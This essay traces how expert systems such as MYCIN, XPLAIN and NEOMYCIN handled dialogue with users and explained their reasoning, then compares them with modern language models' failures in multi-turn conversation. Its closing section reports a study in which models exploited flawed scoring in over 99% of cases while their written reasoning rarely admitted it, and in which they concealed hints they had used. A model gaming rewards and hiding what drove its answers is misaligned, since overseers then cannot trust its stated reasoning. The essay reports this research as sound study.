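Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982), in *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, studied transcripts of a radio talk show on which callers asked an expert for financial advice, treating the show as a "naturally occurring" expert system. They described the exchanges in terms of the participants' motivations, goals, strategies and moves, and concluded that the calls were best understood as negotiations in which caller and expert worked out together what the problem was and what to do about it. They therefore argued that an expert system should let users direct the flow of the dialogue, and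 should consider their goals and expectations both when interpreting what they said and when replying.

Bonnie Webber also co-wrote *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, which includes several exchanges of this kind. In one, an adviser wants a client to hold $10,000 in a money market fund until mid-March and then move it into a longer-term money market certificate, a type of bank deposit. The client wonders about instead buying a Treasury bill, which is a short-term loan to the government. The adviser replies that this is not a bad idea, but the two are almost identical.

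In another exchange, a client who wants US government securities is considering money market certificates, believing they are the same as Treasury bills. This time the adviser answers that they are very different, because a bank backs the certificates and the government backs the bills. Both answers are reasonable, since someone comparing interest rates and maturity dates can treat the two as equivalent, but someone who cares about the issuer cannot. The adviser needs to know what the client wants before saying whether two products are the same.

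Clients could also revisit the facts. One asks what would happen if they postponed their wedding until January 1. MYCIN treated every answer as a fact about the patient, but this client can still choose the wedding date, and the advice may affect that choice.

Alison Kidd's 1985 work on what people seek from advisers suggested the same thing. People wanted a remedy that met their own constraints, so a correct diagnosis could leave their question unanswered. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) cited Kidd's work and the radio study as evidence that human advisers provide many kinds of information that expert systems did not.

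Control of a conversation could pass between the client and the expert. In *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues*, Whittaker and Stenton analysed four telephone calls, totalling 450 turns, in which clients asked an expert for help with software problems. They counted a speaker as in control when he asked a question, gave a command or stated a fact, unless he was only responding to the other person. Someone who just said "yes" or "uh-huh" left control with the other speaker. By these rules, one person kept control for about eight turns at a time.

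Each call also had two parts. In the first, the client introduced all the topics and mostly controlled them. In the second, the expert took over. Clients still interrupted when they thought the expert had missed something, and six times they broke in to contradict the expert or supply a fact. One client accepted the advice to make a backup, then complained that the whole procedure was slow. The expert answered that short cuts could leave him with no system at all. The client's wish to save time came up only after the expert had proposed a slow plan.

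Four calls about one type of problem are a small sample, and Whittaker and Stenton thought the division into two parts might be specific to conversations about faults. But if the division is at all typical, MYCIN's interview resembled only the second half of a consultation.

### Inferring a goal from one question

Some researchers tried to have programs infer what users had not said. Plan recognition is inferring a person's goal from what they say or do, using a store of known plans. James Allen and Raymond Perrault developed an influential version around 1980, using the information desk at a railway station as their setting. Suppose a passenger asks when the train to Montreal leaves. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

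1. The passenger wants to know a departure time.
2. People who come to the desk usually want to board a train or to meet one.
3. Someone meeting a train would ask when it arrives, so this passenger probably wants to board.
4. To board, the passenger has to be at the right gate before the train leaves.
5. The passenger has not mentioned the gate and may not know it, which could prevent them from boarding.

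The program therefore gives the time and the gate, although the passenger asked only for the time.

Human experts often work out what a user wants. *Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation* (Cheikes and Webber, 1989) uses emails between computer users and consultants at the University of California at Berkeley. In one exchange, a user asks whether there is a network link to a machine called ucb-euler and adds that he wants to send mail there. The consultant's reply gives him the form of address to use and explains that mail has to go through another machine, without ever saying yes.

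In another of their examples, someone reports that a laser printer is down and asks for Ira's office phone number. The reply is that Ira is not in the office, and that Dawn, at a different extension, may be able to fix the printer or can page Ira. Ira's number alone would have answered the question correctly, but it would not have helped the person get the printer fixed.

The person asking about the printer had a plan that would not have worked. Such cases were difficult for early plan recognition, which searched a store of valid plans and so could not find one that rested on a mistake. Martha Pollack's later work dealt with this by keeping the adviser's beliefs separate from the user's. *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts* illustrates her analysis with a user who asks whether there is a way to tell the mail program to deliver a message after a particular date or time:

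1. The adviser infers that the user has three actions in mind: telling the mail program to deliver the message later, having the program deliver it then, and so having the message arrive after the chosen time.
2. The user evidently believes that the first would bring about the second, and the second the third.
3. The adviser knows of no such instruction in the mail program, so the first link fails.
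4. The last action is still a sensible goal, and the adviser knows another way to reach it. The user can submit a batch job, a task that the computer runs later, and have the job send the message.

The adviser says no and then suggests the batch job. Pollack's model accounted for the inference but did not specify what a program should say after finding the mistake. It would also have needed extending to cover some everyday cases, such as when a person asks for the combination of the printer room lock and is told that the door is open. That person is mistaken about the state of the door, not the effect of an action.

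Every step in such a chain is a guess, and a program could base many later inferences on a wrong one. In their *Preface* to a 1988 journal issue on user modelling, Kobsa and Wahlster noted that nearly all earlier plan recognition models allowed for an incomplete picture of the user's plan, but not a wrong one. Sandra Carberry's article in that issue discussed how a better program would look for signs that its picture had diverged from the user's real plan and negotiate with the user to find the error.

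A French group tried to reduce guessing about what users wanted by helping them formulate their problem. *Planning for Problem Formulation in Advice-Giving Dialogue*, by Decitre, Grossi and colleagues, describes a prototype that prepared cases for an investment program. That program worked with financial categories such as a cash need (money required on a given date) and an emergency fund. Novices were more likely to think about buying a car in five years, so the prototype stored links from everyday goals to the categories they implied. It first explained what an investment plan consisted of, then asked about each part.

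The prototype also checked whether the parts of a plan were compatible. If a user with $20,000 to invest wanted $5,000 for emergencies and $16,000 for a later purchase, it showed that only $15,000 would be left for the purchase. The user then had to decide which mattered more, which they might not have considered before. Users could change the subject or go back, and the prototype would revise its list of things to discuss. But it could only interpret their wishes as parts of an investment plan, so it couldn't help someone who would have done better to pay off a debt.

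### Stereotypes and turn-taking

A user model is a program's record of what a particular user knows, wants or prefers. Elaine Rich's GRUNDY, which she reported in 1979, was one of the first programs to build one. It recommended books, and began by asking users to describe themselves in a few words. Some of these words activated stereotypes, or sets of assumptions about a type of person.

If a reader wrote "athletic", GRUNDY might assume that the reader liked excitement and had little patience with romance. It gave each assumption a confidence level, combined the assumptions from all the active stereotypes, and chose a book to match. If the reader turned the book down, GRUNDY could ask what was wrong with it and adjust its model of the reader.

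Stereotypes let a program say something useful to a stranger after very little conversation. But Gilbert thought a typical session revealed so little about the user that a program could choose only among a few crude types, which were too vague to help it tailor an answer. GRUNDY also modeled only personality and taste, so it could not tell whether the athletic reader was looking for a present for an uncle.

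Today's phone agents can have much more evidence, because they can consult a record of what the owner has done. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests whether they use it well. Its tasks leave out details, and the agent can infer some of them from the user's history but has to ask about others. In some tasks, the current instruction overrides an old habit, or recent behaviour suggests that a preference has changed. An agent that always books an aisle seat because its owner usually does has a better model of its user than GRUNDY had, but it will be wrong when the owner wants a window seat.

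Gilbert had worked on the Advice System, a British program that advised people about social security benefits. Two computer companies and four universities built it with government support. They were less interested in predicting the user than in letting the user shape the conversation. They drew on conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies in detail how people take turns speaking.

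A program could not plan the whole conversation in advance. When both sides can ask questions and make statements, neither can foresee what the other will say next, and a fixed script forces the user to adapt to the program. People manage without a script because each turn creates an expectation about the next. After a question, they expect an answer, even if the listener asks another question first. For example, if a program asks a claimant whether they pay rent, the claimant might ask whether money given to a parent for board counts, get an answer, and then reply to the original question.

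Most programs of the time asked a question and waited indefinitely for an answer, and the user could not interrupt while the question was appearing. Gilbert pointed out that under the rules people follow in conversation, the user would have a chance to speak at roughly the end of every clause.

Gilbert also suggested that a program could often do without a detailed model of its user. It could assume that the user already knew whatever was needed, and let the user object or ask if that was wrong. People usually talk to strangers this way, and it avoids questioning the user at length at the start. The approach depends on users noticing the problem and having a way to raise it. Gilbert based the case for these principles on studies of human conversation, not on a trial of whether claimants got better advice.

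### The photocopier that followed its own plan

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what happened when users had no good way to raise a problem. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) analyses video recordings of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help program. The users were new to the machine and worked in pairs, so their talk gave her evidence of what they thought was happening.

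Users began by describing the copying job on a display, including whether the original was bound and whether they wanted two-sided copies. The program treated this description as their goal, selected a plan for it, and displayed instructions one step at a time. It moved on based on changes in the machine, such as a raised cover, a closed door or a pressed button. It could not detect users talking or pointing at the wrong part.

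Suchman set out her transcripts in four columns: what the users did and said that the machine could not detect, the few actions that it could, what the machine displayed, and the designers' reason for displaying it. A reader can see where the program's responses stopped fitting what the users were doing, although neither the users nor the program had the information to detect the mismatch at the time.

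When the program detected an action that matched the next step of its plan, it treated the action as that step, even if the users had pressed the right button for the wrong reason. The program then displayed the next instruction, which the users took as confirmation that they had been right. The misunderstanding, which Suchman called a garden path, could continue for several steps.

Users could also believe that something had gone wrong when it had not. To make two-sided copies of a bound document, they had to make a set of loose pages and then feed these through the machine. A pair who did not realise the first stage was only preparation could mistake its output for a failed attempt at the job. The program could not detect their alarm, so it carried on with the instructions.

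Suchman argued that the shortage of sensors was a less basic problem than the designers' assumption that people act by carrying out plans. On that assumption, a program with the right plan could work out what its users were doing. In her view, plans do not determine action. Someone about to take a canoe through rapids may plan to keep left and pass between two rocks, but once in the water has to respond to the current with strokes the plan did not specify. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good position beforehand and, afterwards, describe what happened.

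On this view, conversation works without a complete plan because people keep correcting one another. *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts* quotes Suchman's description of successful communication as "not a product of the absence of trouble but of its repair". Gilbert took this as an objection to programs that inferred users' plans. People can explain their actions afterwards as though they had followed a plan, but they may not have started with a well-defined goal for a program to find.

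Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied for mainstream cognitive science in their 1993 article *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation*. They denied that theories treating the mind as a processor of symbols required people to plan every action in advance. A program could start with a sketchy plan and revise it as it took in information from its surroundings, and the canoeist could be doing the same. They also examined robots and programs offered as alternatives to symbolic theories, and argued that these used symbols too.

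Their reply is a fair answer to the claim that planning programs must be rigid, but it does not solve the photocopier's problem. A program needs evidence that something is wrong before it can revise its plans, and the photocopier's program got almost none. For designers of such programs, what the machine could detect mattered more than which side was right about the mind.

Today's agents receive much more information but can still mistake part of a situation for the whole. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 36 earlier agents on requests to change a record when a second record also matched the user's description. Most agents went ahead with the record they could see when the search displayed one match and only a count showed that another existed, but most stopped when the search listed both. In one test, agents wrote to the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of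 conversations when the search returned that customer first.

The photocopier had no sign of its mistake, whereas these agents could see a count that should have made them check. When the count contradicted something the user had said, such as that a record was empty, the agents stopped about as often as they did when they saw a full listing.

### Early assumptions in long conversations

The radio callers worked out their problems over several turns. Language models often do badly when they receive a task that way. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six types of task, including writing code and solving arithmetic problems. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

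One problem concerns a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then might say three hours, assuming that none melt, but the correct answer is five.

Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1's accuracy on database queries fell from 93% to 46%. Putting all the pieces into a single message almost eliminated the drop, so the rewording was not the cause. The models could often still do the tasks, since their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

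Laban and Hayashi traced the problem partly to early answers. Models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed complete solutions too soon, and then kept relying on those solutions after the user had supplied facts that contradicted them. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote long replies, which left more room for assumptions. Repeating all the user's information in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it reached when given the full instruction at the start.

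Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, criticised the test because the simulated user never told a model that it had assumed something false. A person who read "three hours" would probably reply that the snowballs were melting, which is the kind of repair Suchman considered essential. Laban and Hayashi thought their results, if anything, understated the problem, because the model always had everything it needed by the end of their conversations. Both points have some merit, since a user can easily correct a wrong number of hours but may never see an assumption buried in two hundred lines of code.

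Liu and colleagues attributed the failures to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them. When a user leaves out a requirement, they argued, a larger model can only make a better guess about the average user. They added a second model, called a mediator, to rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request before the assistant answered. The mediator followed a few rules drawn from earlier failures, such as using only figures the user had provided and ignoring the assistant's speculation. GPT-5.2 scored above 90% with complete instructions and 48.5% with split ones. The mediator raised the score on split instructions to 72.6%.

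This result doesn't fit well with their argument about missing information. By the final message the user had supplied every requirement, and the mediator recovered much of the lost accuracy from the same conversation, so much of the problem must have been how the assistant used the information it had. Missing information can explain why the assistant guessed wrong after the first message, but not why it kept to that guess.

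Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much a model's own earlier replies contribute when splitting a task hurts performance. They replayed conversations with each of those replies replaced by "Acknowledged", and average scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations in which splitting the task had hurt performance and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one such replacement improved the result. Answering too early does not usually ruin a conversation, but in some cases a single reply does the damage. The 64% probably somewhat overstates how often this happens, because each conversation had several chances to improve.

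In these tests, the first message always stated the goal, and later messages added details without changing it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates uncertainty about which problem the user means to pose from a lack of information about the case. Jay's melting snowballs are an example of missing information. The radio callers, by contrast, could change what they were asking for when they heard the expert's suggestions.

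Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, came closer to that situation. In one of their tasks, a user is working out the cost of a purchase of four bags. The user then suggests buying two instead, and either accepts or rejects the idea. The total should be $150 if the user accepts and $300 if not. They ran 414 such tasks on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with these average results:

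| How the task reached the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with extra clarification of one detail | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Rejected suggestions did the most harm, though they should make no difference to the answer. The new errors often contained the rejected details, as though mentioning them had been enough to put them into effect. A person thinking aloud about their options would mention and reject many such details.

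The problem was much smaller in programming. When the user spread a coding task over several messages without proposing any changes, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell only from 96% to 93%, and Sonnet 5's from 97% to 88%. On tasks that involved calling software tools, Sonnet 5 fell from 95% to 51%. The eight models tested did not include the strongest of late 2026, so current systems may score higher. But the difference between tasks suggests that general ability is not enough to prevent the failure.

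Training can narrow the performance gap that arises when users reveal a task gradually. Chen and colleagues trained each model on full conversations to match the answers of a copy given only a clear statement of the user's final task. This raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average across four models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that a related method can close much of the gap. These results are evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that better training alone cannot solve the problem, at least when the user eventually says everything that matters.

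According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people don't omit information at random, because they often leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, someone might never mention that snowballs melt.

### Developers' written rules

MYCIN's designers wrote its user's goal into a rule. Developers of language models cannot do that, but they do write instructions for working out the goal. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed.

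The constitution also distinguishes the immediate request from the purpose behind it and from standards the user would not think to state, such as keeping a program in its current language. It warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should likewise consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking. It should usually attempt the task and mention what the user could clarify, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too ambiguous.

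Attempting the task first gives users something to react to, much as the financial adviser's suggestion drew out the client's interest in Treasury bills. But it also produces early answers, which Laban and Hayashi found that models keep relying on. Attempting first therefore works only if users can see the assumption behind the answer and the model drops it when they object.

The constitution limits how far a model should act on a purpose it has inferred. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but it need not fix them. R1, by contrast, completed customers' orders without letting them choose whether to accept the additions.

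## How the programs explained their questions and conclusions

Users also had questions for the programs. A physician might wonder why MYCIN asked where a patient had caught an infection, or how it had concluded that an organism needed treatment. The commands for answering such questions grew out of a tool for MYCIN's developers.

### From RULE to WHY and HOW

Shortliffe added a RULE command to an early version of MYCIN to help with debugging. Typing it in reply to a question displayed the rule that had prompted the question, written in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the Stanford book, reports that the group discussed the command at its weekly meetings and realised that showing the rule in English would give physicians a partial justification for the question.

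MYCIN could translate its own rules into English because they were all built from a library of 60 basic components. The builders wrote an English template for each component, and the program filled in the blanks, so a new rule needed no explanatory text of its own. When the builders published their first journal article on MYCIN in 1973, users could see the current rule but nothing else about the program's reasoning.

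In the same year Gorry, who worked on a kidney disease program at MIT, argued in an article that experts would need to see all the steps and facts behind a conclusion to correct them. The article strongly influenced the Stanford group. Randall Davis, who had joined the project by then, turned the RULE command into WHY and added a second command, HOW. This work became part of TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts find and repair faults in MYCIN's rules.

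*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the history tree, a record that both the WHY and HOW commands used. Each point in the tree stood for a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism, and showed whether the program had asked the user or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. When a rule needed a fact that the program didn't have, finding that fact became a new goal one level lower. Users moved up the tree with WHY and down it with HOW.

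*Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter on TEIRESIAS, gives an example in which MYCIN has asked whether a culture contained a significant number of a certain organism:

1. The user types WHY. The program answers that this will help it determine whether the organism is causing significant disease, and displays rule 54, which connects the two.
2. The user types WHY again. The program needs to know about the disease in order to locate the infection in the body. Rule 21 makes that connection for cultures less than a week old.
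3. The user types WHY a third time. The location matters because, under rule 95, an infection in the abdomen or pelvis would be strong evidence that treatment should cover the Enterobacteriaceae.
4. The user types HOW and the number of that last goal, choosing which organisms to cover. The program reports that rule 162 has already added *Bacteroides* to the list and that it will try rule 115 later.
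5. The user types HOW for rule 162. The program displays the three facts that satisfied it: the culture came from blood, the organism entered through the gut, and the patient is a compromised host.

If the user had supplied a fact directly, HOW produced the answer "You said so" and the number of the question.

The three WHYs in this example went about two-fifths of the way to the top goal. A user in a hurry could type WHY 4 instead, where WHY 10 would reach the top. The program then explained in one sentence that the number of organisms mattered for deciding what the treatment should cover. If that answer was too brief, the user could type EXPLAIN to see the steps in between.

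### What a reasoning trace left unclear

A reasoning trace is a record of the rules and facts that a program used to choose a question or reach a conclusion. TEIRESIAS depended on the assumption that replaying this record at the right level of detail would explain the program's behaviour. *Explanation* acknowledges that the assumption might not hold for every program.

The Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program, helped physicians set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Its explanations could be hard to interpret. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) includes the program's account of how it adjusted for a patient's myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency. The program reported that it had added myxedema to one list of conditions, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to a list of reasons. The important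 step was setting the factor, which reduced the dose, but a physician had to infer that from the 0.67. The other three steps were record-keeping.

MYCIN's traces had similar clutter. In a session that Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reproduced, the program asks whether a patient is a compromised host. The user has to type WHY three times to reach a medical reason for the question:

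- The answer to the first WHY is a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
- The answer to the second is a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the body's defences.
- The answer to the third is a rule that corticosteroids make certain bacteria more likely as a cause of meningitis.

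The first two rules reduced the number of questions the program had to ask. When the user answered no to an earlier question, the program could conclude, without asking about steroids, that the patient had not received them. But these rules came first in the explanation because the trace followed the path of the search.

Davis's adjustable WHY reduced this problem. It measured the distance between two goals as the negative logarithm of the certainty factor of the rule between them, so less certain rules added more distance. A rule with a certainty of 1.0 added none, on the assumption that it was probably a definition or trivial. *Explanation* acknowledges that this was a rough guide, because two rules with the same certainty counted equally even if the user had known one for years and had never heard of the other.

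The builders' unrecorded decisions also shaped the traces. One of MYCIN's rules linked alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis, and it checked that the patient was over 17 before testing for alcoholism. The builders put the age condition first so that the program would not ask whether a small child drank. The printed rule listed both as conditions of the same kind, without showing that alcoholism was evidence while the age check was there to prevent a silly question. Southwick (1991) pointed out in *Explaining reasoning* that rules added purely for efficiency also appeared in explanations.

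Traces were least helpful when a user wanted to know why a program had not reached some conclusion. Gilbert noted that they usually recorded only the rules that had succeeded. MYCIN's history tree included failed rules too, but HOW normally left them out because the designers thought they would not help an ordinary user, though an expert looking for a fault could see them. In one debugging session, the expert disagrees with a diagnosis of *Pseudomonas* and types HOW to see why the program never worked out the organism's general category. Two rules could have settled it. One had failed because it required the patient to have caught the infection in hospital, so the expert starts writing a new rule to cover other cases.

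Physicians could also type questions in English about failed rules, which the program interpreted using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program found the one relevant rule. The user then asked about that rule, and the program explained that it required a round organism, whereas this one was a rod.

Storing the failures made such answers possible, but not easy in general. Gilbert observed that a conclusion can fail to follow for an indefinite number of reasons, most of which would seem irrelevant to the user. A program needs some way to select the reason the user would care about.

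### The tetracycline rule

In April 1975, three months after joining the MYCIN project, William Clancey wrote an essay about a rule he could not understand, which excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that every word was familiar, but he did not know why the rule was correct.

MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth. The program could display the rule and the patient's age, but it did not store the reason for the rule, so it could not answer a user who asked why a child shouldn't be given tetracycline.

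The program did not need the reason to apply the rule correctly. The drug affects growing teeth in much the same way from child to child, so the program could go from the child's age to the decision without checking any steps in between. Physicians also often apply rules without using the reasons behind them. When Clancey asked them to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or produced a reason so slowly and tentatively that they had evidently not been using it.

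But the reason for a rule matters in unusual cases. Clancey noted that experts can break a rule when they know what it is for. Suppose a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug is likely to work. A physician who knows that the drug's danger is stained teeth may decide to use it anyway. A physician who has seen only the rule does not know how serious the harm would be.

Clancey repeatedly encountered this gap while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The students needed reasons, partly because reasons make rules easier to remember, but a full explanation had no obvious end. Explaining how tetracycline binds to bone leads to chemistry and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation can stop when it reaches something the listener already accepts. Most people are satisfied once they hear that tetracycline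 can blacken teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable.

To test the idea, Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each one to a standard account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, the program printed that heavy drinking can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and can make the patient more vulnerable to infection. The reader still had to know how bacteria get from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

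### One question, several meanings

Around 1979 and 1980, members of the Stanford group examined questions that MYCIN had answered badly. They traced some of the failures to missing reasons, like the one behind the tetracycline rule, and others to cases where the program had misinterpreted the user's question. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that some simple questions could mean "four or five different things", depending on what the user knew, what information was available about the patient, and what the user and the program had already discussed.

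The word "why" is a good example. Suppose MYCIN has asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the user wants to know why. *Explanation* describes several things the user could mean:

| What the user wants to know | Could MYCIN answer? |
|---|---|
| What will you use the answer for? | Yes, by displaying the rule and the goal |
| Why ask about this instead of something else? | No |
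| Why ask about it now? | No |
| Why would catching it in hospital make *Pseudomonas* more likely? | No, because the program had no record that such bacteria are common in hospitals |

MYCIN always interpreted WHY as asking why it was important to determine the information it had requested. Before answering, it printed this interpretation in full, beginning "WHY is it important to determine", so users could at least see when it was wrong. They could not correct it, because MYCIN had no other interpretation of WHY.

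The English question routine accepted more kinds of question but did not connect a question with what had come before, so a user who asked about an organism had to name it every time, as in "ORGANISM-1". The routine could handle one kind of mistaken question. If a user asked why the program had not concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, when it had, the program explained how it had reached that conclusion.

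To explain itself well, a program had to find out what the user wanted to know. Designers had avoided the same problem in the consultation itself by fixing its goal in advance. In the spring of 1979, Swartout recorded medical students and fellows as they ran the Digitalis Advisor and asked questions aloud, which he answered. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, which it could have told them. Others asked why it was doing something, such as temporarily lowering a dose, which it could not explain. In that case, the reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. One user was unsure what "stable" meant in a question about kidney function, an ambiguity that Finin and colleagues later discussed. The trials were informal, and Swartout did not count how often each type of question came up.

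### Giving programs the missing reasons

Southwick used a broken-down car to illustrate three ways to answer "why". In the example, a program has concluded that a clogged fuel filter stopped the engine. It could cite the user's report of a spluttering engine and the rule that connects spluttering with a clogged filter. It could describe its strategy, which was to check the fuel system first because the symptoms suggested a fault there. Or it could explain the mechanism, which is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. MYCIN's commands gave only the first kind of answer, and researchers in the 1980s tried to supply the other two.

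Clancey rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN so that the program could explain its strategy. In MYCIN, the strategy was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. The rules moved from general categories to specific ones, testing for meningitis, then for a bacterial cause, then for particular bacteria, but none of them included this plan explicitly. NEOMYCIN separated medical facts from general rules about how to proceed, such as considering a disease's common causes before its unusual ones.

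The change affected the questions as well as the explanations. NEOMYCIN could ask whether the patient was a compromised host before it asked about a specific blood count, much as a physician starts with a broad question. If a user asked why it mattered whether the patient had recently been in hospital, NEOMYCIN could reply that it was completing the picture by looking into her medical history. This explained why the question came up at that point, which MYCIN could not do, but it did not explain why a hospital stay would change the diagnosis.

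Swartout concentrated on mechanism. Programmers know why each step in their program makes sense, but the program can run without that knowledge, just as a person can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder does. Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was to have a computer write the advice program and keep a record of its reasons. It started with two kinds of knowledge:

- a model of medical causes, including the fact that low potassium and too much digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm
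- general principles of treatment, such as reducing the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes the drug's harmful effects worse

XPLAIN matched the principle to the causes and wrote a step that checked the patient's potassium and lowered the dose if it was low. It wrote a similar step for high calcium. When the finished program asked for the potassium level and the user typed "why?", it explained that low potassium and extra digitalis could disturb the heartbeat in the same way, so it would reduce the dose. When the user then asked "why?" about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that referred back to potassium. The program also left out the record-keeping steps, because Swartout had marked them as of no medical interest.

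When asked about calcium, the old Digitalis Advisor had only listed its goals, which were to begin therapy, check sensitivities, and check sensitivity due to calcium. XPLAIN's answer is clearly better for a physician who wants a medical reason. But XPLAIN required far more work, because someone had to write out the causes and principles before it could produce any advice. At the time of the paper, it had recreated only major portions of the old program. It also did not help with unclear terms such as "stable".

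### Fitting the explanation to the listener

Even a complete set of reasons could be too much for one user and too little for another. Weiner's BLAH (1980), which Gilbert reviewed, was one of the first programs to adapt a trace to its reader. It kept one view of all the knowledge the program could use and another of what the user supposedly knew already. To explain a conclusion, BLAH removed what the user knew, divided the rest into smaller explanations with linking phrases, and turned the result into English. Weiner based the rules for dividing explanations on a study of how people explain things to one another. Users could also ask why BLAH preferred one recommendation to another, a comparison that MYCIN's WHY did not make.

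Jerry Wallis began work on a similar prototype at Stanford in 1980. It rated the complexity of each rule and concept, then chose what to include based on the user's expertise and how much detail the user wanted. Both programs depended on an accurate model of what the user knew. If BLAH's model wrongly showed that a user understood a term, the program would remove the sentence the user needed to understand it.

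Johanna Moore and William Swartout found a way to make such mistakes less harmful in their work on Explainable Expert Systems, a University of Southern California project that developed XPLAIN's approach further. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris criticised earlier programs for "one-shot" explanations. These programs could explain something in only one way, so they could not help a user who did not understand the first explanation. They also could not answer questions about an explanation because they had no record of how they had put it together.

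Moore and Swartout's program planned each explanation before writing it and saved the plan, which recorded the purpose of each part of the text and the facts about the subject or user that made that part suitable. If the user asked for clarification, the program could use the plan to work out which part had caused the trouble, check how it had explained that part, and try a longer version or a different approach. It could also resume an explanation after an interruption.

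The project tested its methods on a program that advised people writing code in the language LISP. The program might recommend replacing the instruction SETQ with SETF. A program built from simple replacement rules could give only "better style" as the reason. This one also stored the facts that SETF works on more kinds of data and that using the more general instruction makes code easier to maintain. Some programmers would disagree, so Paris thought they should see the argument and decide for themselves whether to take the advice. A novice who didn't know which kinds of data these were could ask the program to define them.

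The follow-up method depended less on guessing the user's needs correctly at the start, because the user's next question would show what the first answer lacked. Clancey later regretted not having seen explanation this way. The 1981 paper had treated the program as an expert passing on its knowledge, but by 1993 Clancey thought the program and user should work out explanations together, as callers and experts did on the radio show that Pollack and colleagues studied.

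### Written reasoning in language models

MYCIN's trace recorded the computation itself. The program wrote the history tree as it applied its rules, so when it displayed rule 54, it was actually using that rule. The design of TEIRESIAS put accuracy ahead of clarity, and *Explanation* mentions the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" to hide MYCIN's less impressive behaviour. The trace omitted some steps, such as the part of the final drug choice made in LISP code that WHY and HOW could not reach.

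Many of today's language models write out their reasoning before answering. This text looks like a trace, and it can influence the answer because the model uses its earlier words as input for later ones. But the model computes each word through a very large number of numerical operations, and nothing ensures that the text includes the factors in that computation that determined the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something important. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a copy of the answer in the question's hidden data. When the models switched to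 the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average and R1's 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

They also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Someone reading that reasoning to learn why a model chose a wrong answer would nearly always have found some other reason.

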